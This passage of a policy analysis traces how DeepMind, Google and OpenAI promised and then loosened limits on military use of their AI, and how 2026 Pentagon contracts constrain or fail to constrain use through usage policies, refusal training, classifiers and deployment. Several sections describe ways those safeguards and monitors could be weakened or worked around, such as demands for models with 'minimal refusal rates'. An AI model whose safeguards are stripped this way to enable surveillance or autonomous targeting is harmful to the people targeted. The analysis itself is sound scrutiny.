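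Nobody has published the contract, but when Perrigo said to Hassabis in 2025 that he had signed one barring military use, Hassabis did not dispute it. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine 1843, describes a related document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. An anonymous source told Hodson that it gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. An agreement of that kind would give the board no say over an ordinary model that Google sold to an army, so the bar on military use had to be a separate commitment.

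The promise was awkward to enforce. If the other party to it was DeepMind, Google owned that party after the acquisition. The founders may have had rights of their own, but they would have had to sue their employer to enforce them.

The ethics board met only once before Google replaced it with a company-wide ethics policy, TIME later reported. In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had formally met. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, defended the silence. He said the board was supposed to deal with long-term issues, so doing the job well probably mattered more than doing it quickly.

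In October 2017 DeepMind (2017) announced an ethics research unit and declared that all uses of AI "should remain under meaningful human control". The unit was to study what that meant, but the announcement gave it no say over Google's customers.

DeepMind's work in health care showed early on how much an owner could change. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that his team would never link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. He also set up a panel of outside reviewers who were free to speak in public. In November 2018 Google took over the health division, and Hodson reports that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract had moved yet and that none would without the hospital's consent. One panel member had already resigned because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. The panel's chairman disagreed, saying its freedom to speak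 made it more radical than that. The panel could embarrass Google but had no power to block a reorganisation.

The rest of DeepMind moved toward military work more slowly. Its leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy from Google in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team. Google put DeepMind's technology into its cloud software, which it sold to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. "I do think this isn't really our decision any more," one DeepMind employee told TIME.

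Hassabis concluded that he had been wrong to rely on formal safeguards. He told his biographer that nobody could count on a governance board to do the right thing in a crisis, and that anyone who sets strict limits years in advance will probably set them in the wrong places. His experience supports the first claim, but the second is harder to accept for the ban on military use, which was clear enough to apply and which Google stopped following.

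### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Google's next promise came after pressure from its staff. The company was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK. Management first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it. Maven continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

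In June 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published AI Principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. These included surveillance that violates international norms, and weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

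The weapons exclusion in Google's 2018 list was narrower than it sounded, because it depended on a technology's principal purpose. Maven sorted video, so the exclusion might well have allowed it. It would almost certainly have allowed a general-purpose language model, whose main purpose is not to injure people. Even if Google had kept the whole list, its lawyers could have argued that it allowed Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks.

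Google's AI principles did lead it to give up some business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. It also said it lacked some required security certifications, so the principles may have been only part of the reason.

Employees later used the same principles against the company. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with armed forces. They wanted the company to investigate which military customers it had, cut off their access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to keep them out in future. TIME reported that three months later Google had done none of this. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy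 AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. Several Google workers told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did on its systems, which would make those terms hard to enforce.

### A personal pledge

In July 2018, a month after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk signed, as did Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google. DeepMind also signed as an organisation. More than 5,000 people have now signed the pledge.

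The pledge went further than Google's principles because it covered supporting such weapons as well as building them. It also had no end date and made no exception for cases where a rival built them first. But it had no procedure for deciding whether a signer had broken it, and signers disagree about what counts as support.

Suppose a signer helps build a general model, and his employer sells it to a military that wants autonomous weapons, with the employer keeping no right to refuse particular uses. Turner thinks this looks very much like supporting the development of those weapons. The signer could reply that failing to prohibit a use is different from contributing to it. He could add that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone, as a Google DeepMind researcher says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The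 same researcher worries that the contracts set a precedent for later models without those limits. Turner answers that a company that agrees not to look at how its model is used is still responsible for what it would have seen.

Turner is more convincing when he argues that a signer in that position owes it to the public to explain how his job is consistent with the pledge, say that he no longer holds to it, or leave the job. Hassabis has given part of such an explanation. He told Axios in February 2025 that he was on record against lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them". Musk's name also remains on the pledge, although xAI has accepted the Pentagon's terms.

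### Google withdraws the exclusion

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Hassabis announced the change in a blog post with James Manyika, the Google executive responsible for research, technology and society. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complex, and that democracies should lead AI development. They also wrote that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

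Ten days later Hassabis gave Axios a further reason. He said that large language models were no longer confined to companies such as Google and OpenAI, and that there were now "tons of models available", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary. He also said that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh difficult cases.

These reasons explain why Google wanted to do more for governments, but not why it had to drop the exclusion. The 2018 principles already allowed the cyber defence and biosecurity work that Hassabis wanted Google to do. If Google had only wanted to do more of that work, it could have kept its promise not to build weapons. Either it expected requests for things the exclusion would have forbidden, or it no longer wanted to argue with customers and staff about where the exclusion applied.

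Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harm. This is partly true, since the 2018 document allowed technologies that might cause harm if Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But its weapons and surveillance exclusions did not depend on that test. Turner objects that nobody can be caught breaking a rule of deciding each case on its merits. An employee could check a contract against the 2018 list, as DeepMind staff did in 2024, but under the present wording he can only say that he would have weighed the benefits and harms differently.

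### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI never promised in its founding documents to stay out of military work. In its charter of April 2018, it committed to avoid "enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", wording that both opponents and supporters of military work could accept.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited weapons development and, as a separate item, "military and warfare". On 10 January OpenAI published a rewritten policy without the second item. Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI kept a rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons. A spokesperson said that the company wanted simpler principles that people could remember and apply, and that some national security uses fitted its mission. The company's main example was work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on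 tools to secure open-source software that much infrastructure depends on.

Under the old wording, a military hospital could not be sure it was allowed to use ChatGPT for paperwork, so there was a case for changing the policy. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed exceptions. Instead it deleted the ban, which made the rules depend on how customers use its products rather than who they are, and use is much harder for outsiders to see.

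In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American company that makes drones and military software, to improve systems that detect and respond to attacking drones. OpenAI presented this as defensive work that its policy allowed. The Washington Post reported that some employees were unconvinced and asked how the company would stop the systems from being used against aircraft with people aboard. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025, 17 months after it deleted the ban on military use from its policy.

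The usage policy was also a weaker promise than many readers probably thought, because it bound only OpenAI's customers. OpenAI could have enforced the ban against an army that signed up for ChatGPT, but the public had no right to hold OpenAI to it. The company could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, and did so without an announcement.

### Who could hold the companies to their word

| Promise | Who could change or end it | Who could enforce it |
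|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's bar on military use, 2014 | Google, perhaps only with the founders' consent | Possibly the founders, against their employer |
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Google and DeepMind | Its members, over AGI only |
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | Google | Google's own reviewers |
| Pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 | Each signer, for himself | Nobody |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | The board of OpenAI's non-profit | The same board |
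| OpenAI's ban on military use, to January 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI, against its customers |

A promise restrains a company when someone who wants it kept can impose serious consequences for breaking it. Almost everyone in the right-hand column either worked for the company that made the promise or had made it themselves.

OpenAI's board looked like the strongest of these bodies because it had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, in a dispute unrelated to the military. Nearly all of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and this pressure forced the board to bring him back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

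Internal review can still work when a project's purpose is obvious. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, while Google officially cited a lack of resources. A reviewer can see what a drone swarm might do without knowing much about the customer. About ten weeks later, Google signed a contract for a general model on classified networks. Such a contract gives a reviewer much less to go on, since the government will not tell Google which operations the model supported.

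Outside pressure had produced one of these promises, Google's principles, and it had come from the staff. In 2026 the staff tried again.

### The campaign inside Google in 2026

The fullest account of this campaign comes from Turner, who helped lead it and resigned in protest. He warns readers that they cannot check his descriptions of private conversations.

Turner first complained in January about Google selling cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people. He emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud and got no answer. In late February, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he turned to Google's own negotiations over classified work. Senior managers told him not to worry, because Google's leaders would never sign an "any lawful use" agreement. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would sign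 one.

Turner doubted that a mass petition, or even the resignation of 100 engineers, would persuade Google. He thought the company depended on a few people it could not replace, and that one of them might be enough to persuade it. He chose Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge. By Turner's count, about 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean within a day or two; press reports gave a lower figure.

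In March Turner also recruited signers for a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean signed it. Such briefs let outsiders give judges information or arguments. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one that employees of OpenAI and Google filed on 13 March "in Their Personal Capacities". A few days later, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from Maven in 2018 and its researchers were now backing Anthropic.

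Turner used his holiday to write the 25-page counter-proposal that he later sent to Hassabis. It would have allowed most military work, including missile defence and logistics, but set two limits. Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. It also could not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already under investigation, whatever their nationality. The second limit was broader than Anthropic's, which protects only Americans.

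Under Turner's proposal, seven senior employees chosen by the chief scientist, two of them from Google's cloud business, would have reviewed defence contracts. They could have delayed a contract by up to ten days, and management could have overruled them, but a yearly report would have told Google's AI staff about every time management did so. Turner was trying to make a broken promise visible inside the company. The proposal was modest enough that management could have accepted it without giving up control of any decision.

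Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead this group, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the document to Hassabis, and it stalled with the policy staff. Turner says the people who discussed it with him liked it but expected a reply to take months, and the Pentagon had set a July deadline. In late April he also signed the letter from some 600 employees against all classified work, although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. Within days he learned of Google's agreement from a group chat.

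Other sources confirm the outline of Turner's account. The New York Times reported the petition to Dean, the docket shows the brief, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Turner resigned in June and named the Pentagon deal as the trigger. Turner is the only source for what happened to the counter-proposal. He also believes that Dean never threatened to leave, which he infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract. That is weak evidence, since the contract would be the same if Dean had pressed Pichai hard and lost.

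Google has defended the agreement without answering Turner's account in any detail. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to, and it called its terms a responsible way to support national security. The memo did not explicitly mention the new contract, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust the leadership, IBTimes UK reports.

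Few people left over the contract. Turner knows of only one other who did, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android software. Dean left in August 2026, on the day Hassabis went from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman. Nobody has established a link between the Pentagon deal and either move. In a comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the version of Turner's essay on the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Turner says Dean is now honouring his pledge, whatever his reason for leaving.

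### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The 2026 protest letter had about 600 signatures when Google signed the deal and perhaps 1,000 a week later, far fewer than the 4,000 in 2018. Google's parent company had grown from about 85,000 employees to more than 180,000, so the share of staff who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent to roughly half of 1 per cent. The 2026 signers did, however, include around 20 directors and vice-presidents.

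Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks the job market explains part of the fall. Technology companies have been cutting jobs, and some of their managers believe AI may replace engineers, so a threat to resign worries them less than it used to. She also told Fortune that Google learned from Maven how employees organise. It shut down many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network, and began to police internal discussion. Some people who might have signed never heard about the contract because Google did not announce it to them.

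DeepMind's researchers are a partial exception to the argument about jobs. Nolan describes rivals poaching them and Google paying large bonuses to keep them. Turner's plan depended on their bargaining power, and the scarcest researchers did have it, but as far as outsiders can tell, they did not use it.

Google also had much more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it gave up a contract reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though executives had hoped for much more, and the government did not punish it. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had signed. Only one company had refused, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. Google has a lot of other business with the US government. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, had already speculated that the company dropped its weapons exclusion in 2025 because it feared the Trump administration would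 treat it badly, though he said he had no inside information.

The staff who wrote in 2026 were also asking for more than the Maven protesters had. Google could satisfy the protesters by letting one contract lapse, but turning down all classified work, as the 2026 staff wanted, would have shut it out of a large and growing market.

Staff pressure still had some effect at OpenAI. When the company announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Nolan reports that Altman conceded the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened part of it. OpenAI's employees had customers on their side, and the company gave up little, since it kept the contract and the Pentagon agreed to the change. Google had also given up little when it withdrew from Maven. Three cases cannot settle the matter, but they fit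 the explanation that employees can win concessions when management has to give up little, and that in 2026 nobody at Google, except perhaps Turner, was asking for such a concession.

In May 2026, some DeepMind employees in London sought more lasting leverage by asking Google to recognise two unions. They wanted to end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Fortune (2026) reports that 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the bid, though DeepMind's staff as a whole have not voted. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. The two sides also disagree about which employees the unions would represent. The unions could try to force recognition through the statutory procedure, but British law would then require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so it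 could still refuse to discuss its military customers.

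## How limits on military use are written and enforced

Once a company has sold a model to the Pentagon, its founder's limits depend entirely on contract terms, software and a few employees with security clearance. Anthropic had the strictest wording of the three best-documented suppliers but almost no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI accepted looser wording but says it controls the software. Google reportedly has the loosest wording and has agreed to adjust its software when the government asks.

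### Six layers of control

A company can put a limit in any of six layers.

| Layer | What it can stop | Who can see a breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbidden use by customers who accepted the policy and keep to it | The customer | The company |
| Contract clause | The same, with legal consequences for a breach | The customer, unless someone tells the company | Both sides together |
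| Model training | Requests that look harmful in themselves | The user | The developer, by supplying a new model |
| Filters and monitoring | Requests that match a known pattern of misuse | Whoever receives the alerts | Whoever runs the filters |
| Place of deployment | Use where the model is not available, such as on a drone without a data link | Whoever runs the computers | Both sides, through the contract |
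| Company staff with clearance | Misuse that they notice and have the power to stop | The staff, within secrecy rules | The company, which assigns them, and the government, which clears them |

A usage policy covers only the customers who have accepted it. OpenAI still banned military use in 2023, but the Pentagon used its models, according to OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar. The Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which held a licence to the technology and offered it through its Azure cloud under different policies.

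A contract binds the government directly, and neither side can change it alone, but the remedy for a breach is limited. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms. It would first have to learn of the violation, and most of the evidence would be classified.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and these refusals don't depend on anyone detecting a violation. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). But a model has only the text it is given. If an analyst asks it to sort a table of phone locations, it may have no way to tell how the analyst will use the result.

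The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that refuses fewer requests, according to contract documents The Intercept obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks this probably means few or no safeguards.

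OpenAI says that the document is an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said the document was not the final text. The Intercept had asked for signed contracts only, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading for its section on Mission Models, but the Pentagon has blacked out everything under it. OpenAI may be right about what it signed, but even by its account, the Pentagon tried to write a low refusal rate into the contract.

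A classifier is a filter, separate from the model, that scores prompts or answers for signs of prohibited use. It can block a request or flag it for a person to examine, and whoever runs it decides which uses it should catch. Engineers can update a classifier without retraining the model, which makes it the easiest technical layer to tighten or loosen.

Where a model is deployed largely determines who can monitor its use and enforce the limits. In its own cloud, a company can watch the traffic, update its filters and cut off access. On a classified network, the government or a contractor may run the computers, and the company may see nothing. On a device in the field, such as a drone's computer, the model can work without a connection, so nobody at the company could intervene during an attack. OpenAI's agreement is for a cloud service in classified environments, which falls somewhere between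 the first two cases. OpenAI says it runs and updates the classifiers there, but it has not explained how much of the traffic its staff can read.

OpenAI is sending engineers with security clearance to help the government, and says cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person has to approve something before it happens, but OpenAI doesn't claim that its researchers will approve individual uses. These staff might notice a prohibited project that no filter flagged, but secrecy rules would restrict what they could tell colleagues without clearance and bar them from telling the public.

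### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how these layers worked in Claude Gov. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

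Once Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down the deployed copy. The court called the limits on Pentagon use "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technologically. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would not have learned of it from its own systems.

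In March, the AI commentator thezvi gave a different account in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, relying partly on private sources. He wrote that Claude Gov had classifiers that could block requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court's version is more likely to be right. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because the government had accused it of keeping a back door, but the government had strong reason to contest the point and still conceded it.

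OpenAI's complaint that other laboratories rely mainly on usage policies was therefore roughly correct as far as Anthropic is concerned.

Anthropic's one other source of leverage was that it could decline to supply the Pentagon with its next model. Engineers cannot patch a Claude model as they patch ordinary software, so every improvement requires a new model, and without one the Pentagon would slowly fall behind. But withholding a new model would deny it for permitted uses as well as forbidden ones, and Anthropic would have no reason to do so unless it learned of a breach.

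### Where the "any lawful use" clause comes from

Anthropic had so little technical control that it depended on its contract. The memorandum of 9 January 2026 made the Pentagon's earlier request for "all lawful uses" a requirement for every supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memorandum in which the Department of War (2026) set out its strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

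The order bound Pentagon officials but could not by itself change contracts that companies had already signed, so the department had to persuade its suppliers one at a time. According to Defense One (2026), the clause means that a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

Other parts of the memorandum make it harder for a supplier to insist on limits. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. This puts a company that needs longer to test a military version at a disadvantage. He also ordered designs that let the department quickly replace one supplier's component with another's. A new board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth told his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of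 imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend.

At the start of May the Pentagon announced that seven companies had accepted "any lawful use" on classified networks. Claw Times, a small site relaying a report in The Guardian, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2026) names xAI, another Musk company, instead of SpaceX, and says only Anthropic refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. With seven suppliers, the department can do without any one of them, so a company that wants an exception has less bargaining power.

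MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes standard contract language that the department issued in October 2026 against "ideological" bias in language models. Officials may now ask a supplier for its acceptable use policy and for information about training, content moderation and safeguards. If the department objects to an output, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. The rules are about accuracy and political slant and would not obviously cover a refusal to choose a target, but they give officials a formal way to dispute how a company has trained its model.

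### Three sets of terms

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy with fewer limits than the public one | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
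| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance, perhaps with the same qualification |
| Filters | A monitor that cannot intervene | OpenAI controls them | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |
| What the public can read | A summary in court records | Excerpts that OpenAI chose, and a redacted contract | Phrases from a news report |

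Anthropic's two exclusions can prohibit uses that are legal, so they were incompatible with an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic has not published the full text.

According to thezvi, in talks over new terms the Pentagon offered to affirm that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" would let the department get around the limit. If officers decided that an override was not appropriate, perhaps because an enemy might use it, the terms would not require one.

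Near the end of the negotiations, thezvi reports, the department was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. He thinks the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons. If his sources are right, surveillance was harder to settle than weapons, although weapons received more public attention.

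OpenAI's agreement permits all lawful purposes and then restates some existing rules. The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is narrower than OpenAI's public red line, which rules out directing autonomous weapons at all. The difference depends on how often some rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, but that may not amount to control of each attack, so on a strict reading the clause might forbid very little.

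The February text on surveillance similarly barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" a list of laws and orders, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work. It also barred use for domestic law enforcement, except where the law already allows the military to take part.

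The March amendment goes further, stating that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), citing Axios' sources, reports that the two sides had not formally signed this language when OpenAI published it.

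Google has published nothing comparable. Outsiders know about its Pentagon contract mainly from The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out that The Information's account rests on a single anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" part, though it might be the same person. A Google spokesperson confirmed the amended contract and said the company still opposes "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight".

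TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) relays the fullest version of the contract's wording. The two sides agree that Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, "including target selection", and "should not be used for" them. The sentence ends with an exception for uses that people appropriately oversee and control. The contract also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

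According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the words "should not be used for" in Google's contract carry no legal weight, so a use they describe as unwelcome would not breach the contract. The phrase about human oversight in the same sentence can also apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make mass surveillance acceptable as long as somebody supervised it. Google's lawyers may not have meant that, but nobody can rule it out without seeing the rest of the contract.

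### Where critics expect the limits to fail

Much of the criticism concerns OpenAI, partly because it has published enough for critics to examine. Tech Policy Press argues that OpenAI treats compliance with the law as a sufficient safeguard against surveillance, even though the Pentagon's own position implies that mass surveillance is sometimes legal. If so, a promise to obey the law does not rule out the conduct people are worried about. The law can also change, since a president can rewrite an executive order and the Pentagon its directives.

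OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. According to thezvi, almost every lawyer who gave an opinion disagreed. He is confident that the surveillance paragraph doesn't tie the contract to current law, but he sees a better case that the sentence on weapons that cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, does.

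Even that sentence restricts the Pentagon less than OpenAI suggests. The date applies to the requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems go through rigorous testing. The separate ban on independently directing weapons depends on an undated "Department policy". If the Pentagon loosens the directive, as it may when it finishes the update that President Trump ordered in June, OpenAI could probably insist on the old testing standard, but it would have a much weaker claim that the old rules on human judgment still applied.

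The word "intentionally" is another weak point in the March amendment, because a limit that depends on the user's intention would not cover data the model collects without the user intending it. If an analyst studies a foreign network and the model pulls in the records of thousands of Americans who had some contact with it, the amendment may not apply, since the analyst did not set out to watch Americans. It also has no rule for what should happen to the records afterwards. Amodei had warned the Pentagon of something close to this in an email during the talks, and the court noted Anthropic's fear that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

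A dispute about software is harder to resolve, because it depends on contract language that OpenAI has not published. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed that if a customer has a right to all lawful uses, the supplier's filter may not refuse a lawful request. On that view, a filter could enforce only limits already in the contract. OpenAI assumes the opposite. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it could block a use even if the Pentagon's lawyers approved it.

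Many of OpenAI's assurances depend on this theory. If it is right, the weaknesses in the wording matter less, because OpenAI can set its classifiers to match its own red lines. But if the theory is wrong, or the Pentagon objects each time a filter gets in the way, only the wording limits military use. The Pentagon's attempt to require minimal refusal rates suggests that it saw refusals as something to negotiate down. Google reportedly promised to adjust its filters at the government's request, which would give the government control over them.

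OpenAI also says its cloud architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is an advantage over Anthropic, which could verify nothing. But OpenAI is also the supplier, so it could lose a large contract if it reports a breach, and it concedes that its view of highly sensitive work may be limited. None of the companies' published terms give a role to a court, regulator or outside auditor.

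Outsiders have had trouble reading the contracts. In March, The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language and received links to the company's earlier statements. Six months later, a public records lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, writes that only one of these documents, OpenAI's, covers use on classified networks. The government still had to give The Intercept the equivalent documents for the other companies.

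The papers also show the Pentagon relying on its suppliers to assess their own products. According to the AI Now Institute, the contracts call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with their next models. The companies know the most about those models, but Khlaaf objects that a company reporting on its own risks has a conflict of interest, and she wants independent assessment instead. An independent assessor would need the Pentagon to grant clearance and the companies to grant access to their systems.

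### A drone group that chooses its own targets

Suppose an officer marks out ten square kilometres of a battlefield and orders a group of armed drones to attack military vehicles there for an hour. A language model in a data centre analyses the drones' video, selects each vehicle to attack and sends instructions over a radio link. The officer watches and can call off the attack, but does not approve individual targets. Senior Pentagon officials have reviewed the system and signed the approvals the directive requires.

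Anthropic's terms seem to forbid an operation in which an officer chooses the area and can stop the attack, but no human decides on the individual attacks. However, thezvi describes the exclusion as covering autonomous weapons "without a human in the kill chain", and the Pentagon could argue that the officer is in that chain. The outcome would depend on the exact wording of the contract. Anthropic would probably win, but it could not see the prompts and would learn of the operation only if somebody told it.

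Under OpenAI's contract, the answer depends on whether any law or policy "requires human control" of each attack. The directive does not clearly require it, and in this example the officials who apply the directive have already approved the system. The clause therefore probably allows the operation, though OpenAI's public red line prohibits it.

OpenAI says it is confident this cannot happen, and its main reason is that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device. A drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio does need one, but the drones in this example stay connected and don't. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only condition made no difference, because the models would run in the cloud anyway. The condition also guards against fewer weapons if armies can keep their drones online.

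The remaining means of enforcement are OpenAI's filters and staff. A classifier could plausibly recognise a stream of requests to pick vehicles out of drone video, and OpenAI could refuse them. The Pentagon would then say that it had bought the right to all lawful uses, and the two sides would have to resolve whether the contract allowed the refusal, possibly during a battle.

If The Information has reported Google's terms correctly, they would give the company little basis to object. The words "including target selection" seem to describe this case, but they apply only where appropriate human oversight and control are missing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, notes that appropriate oversight doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and ordering fire. An officer watching a screen may be enough. Google would have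 no veto, and if its filters blocked the requests, the Pentagon could ask Google to help change them.

### Purchased location data on Americans

Suppose a Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies buys a year of location records for several million phones in the United States from a commercial data seller. An analyst asks an AI model which phones were near a particular mosque on Fridays, where their owners live, and which of them later travelled abroad. No court has issued a warrant, and Amodei reads current law as not requiring one.

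Anthropic's exclusion is meant to prevent almost exactly this practice. But "mass domestic surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, as thezvi notes, and Anthropic has not published a definition. The Pentagon could say that a question about one mosque is not "mass" surveillance. Anthropic could answer that the model had to search the movements of millions of people to find a few hundred. As with the drones, the company would have no way of knowing that the search took place.

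OpenAI's February wording would probably have allowed the search. It banned only "unconstrained" monitoring, as judged under laws that let the government buy such data. The March amendment names commercially acquired data and, on an ordinary reading, forbids the analyst's search.

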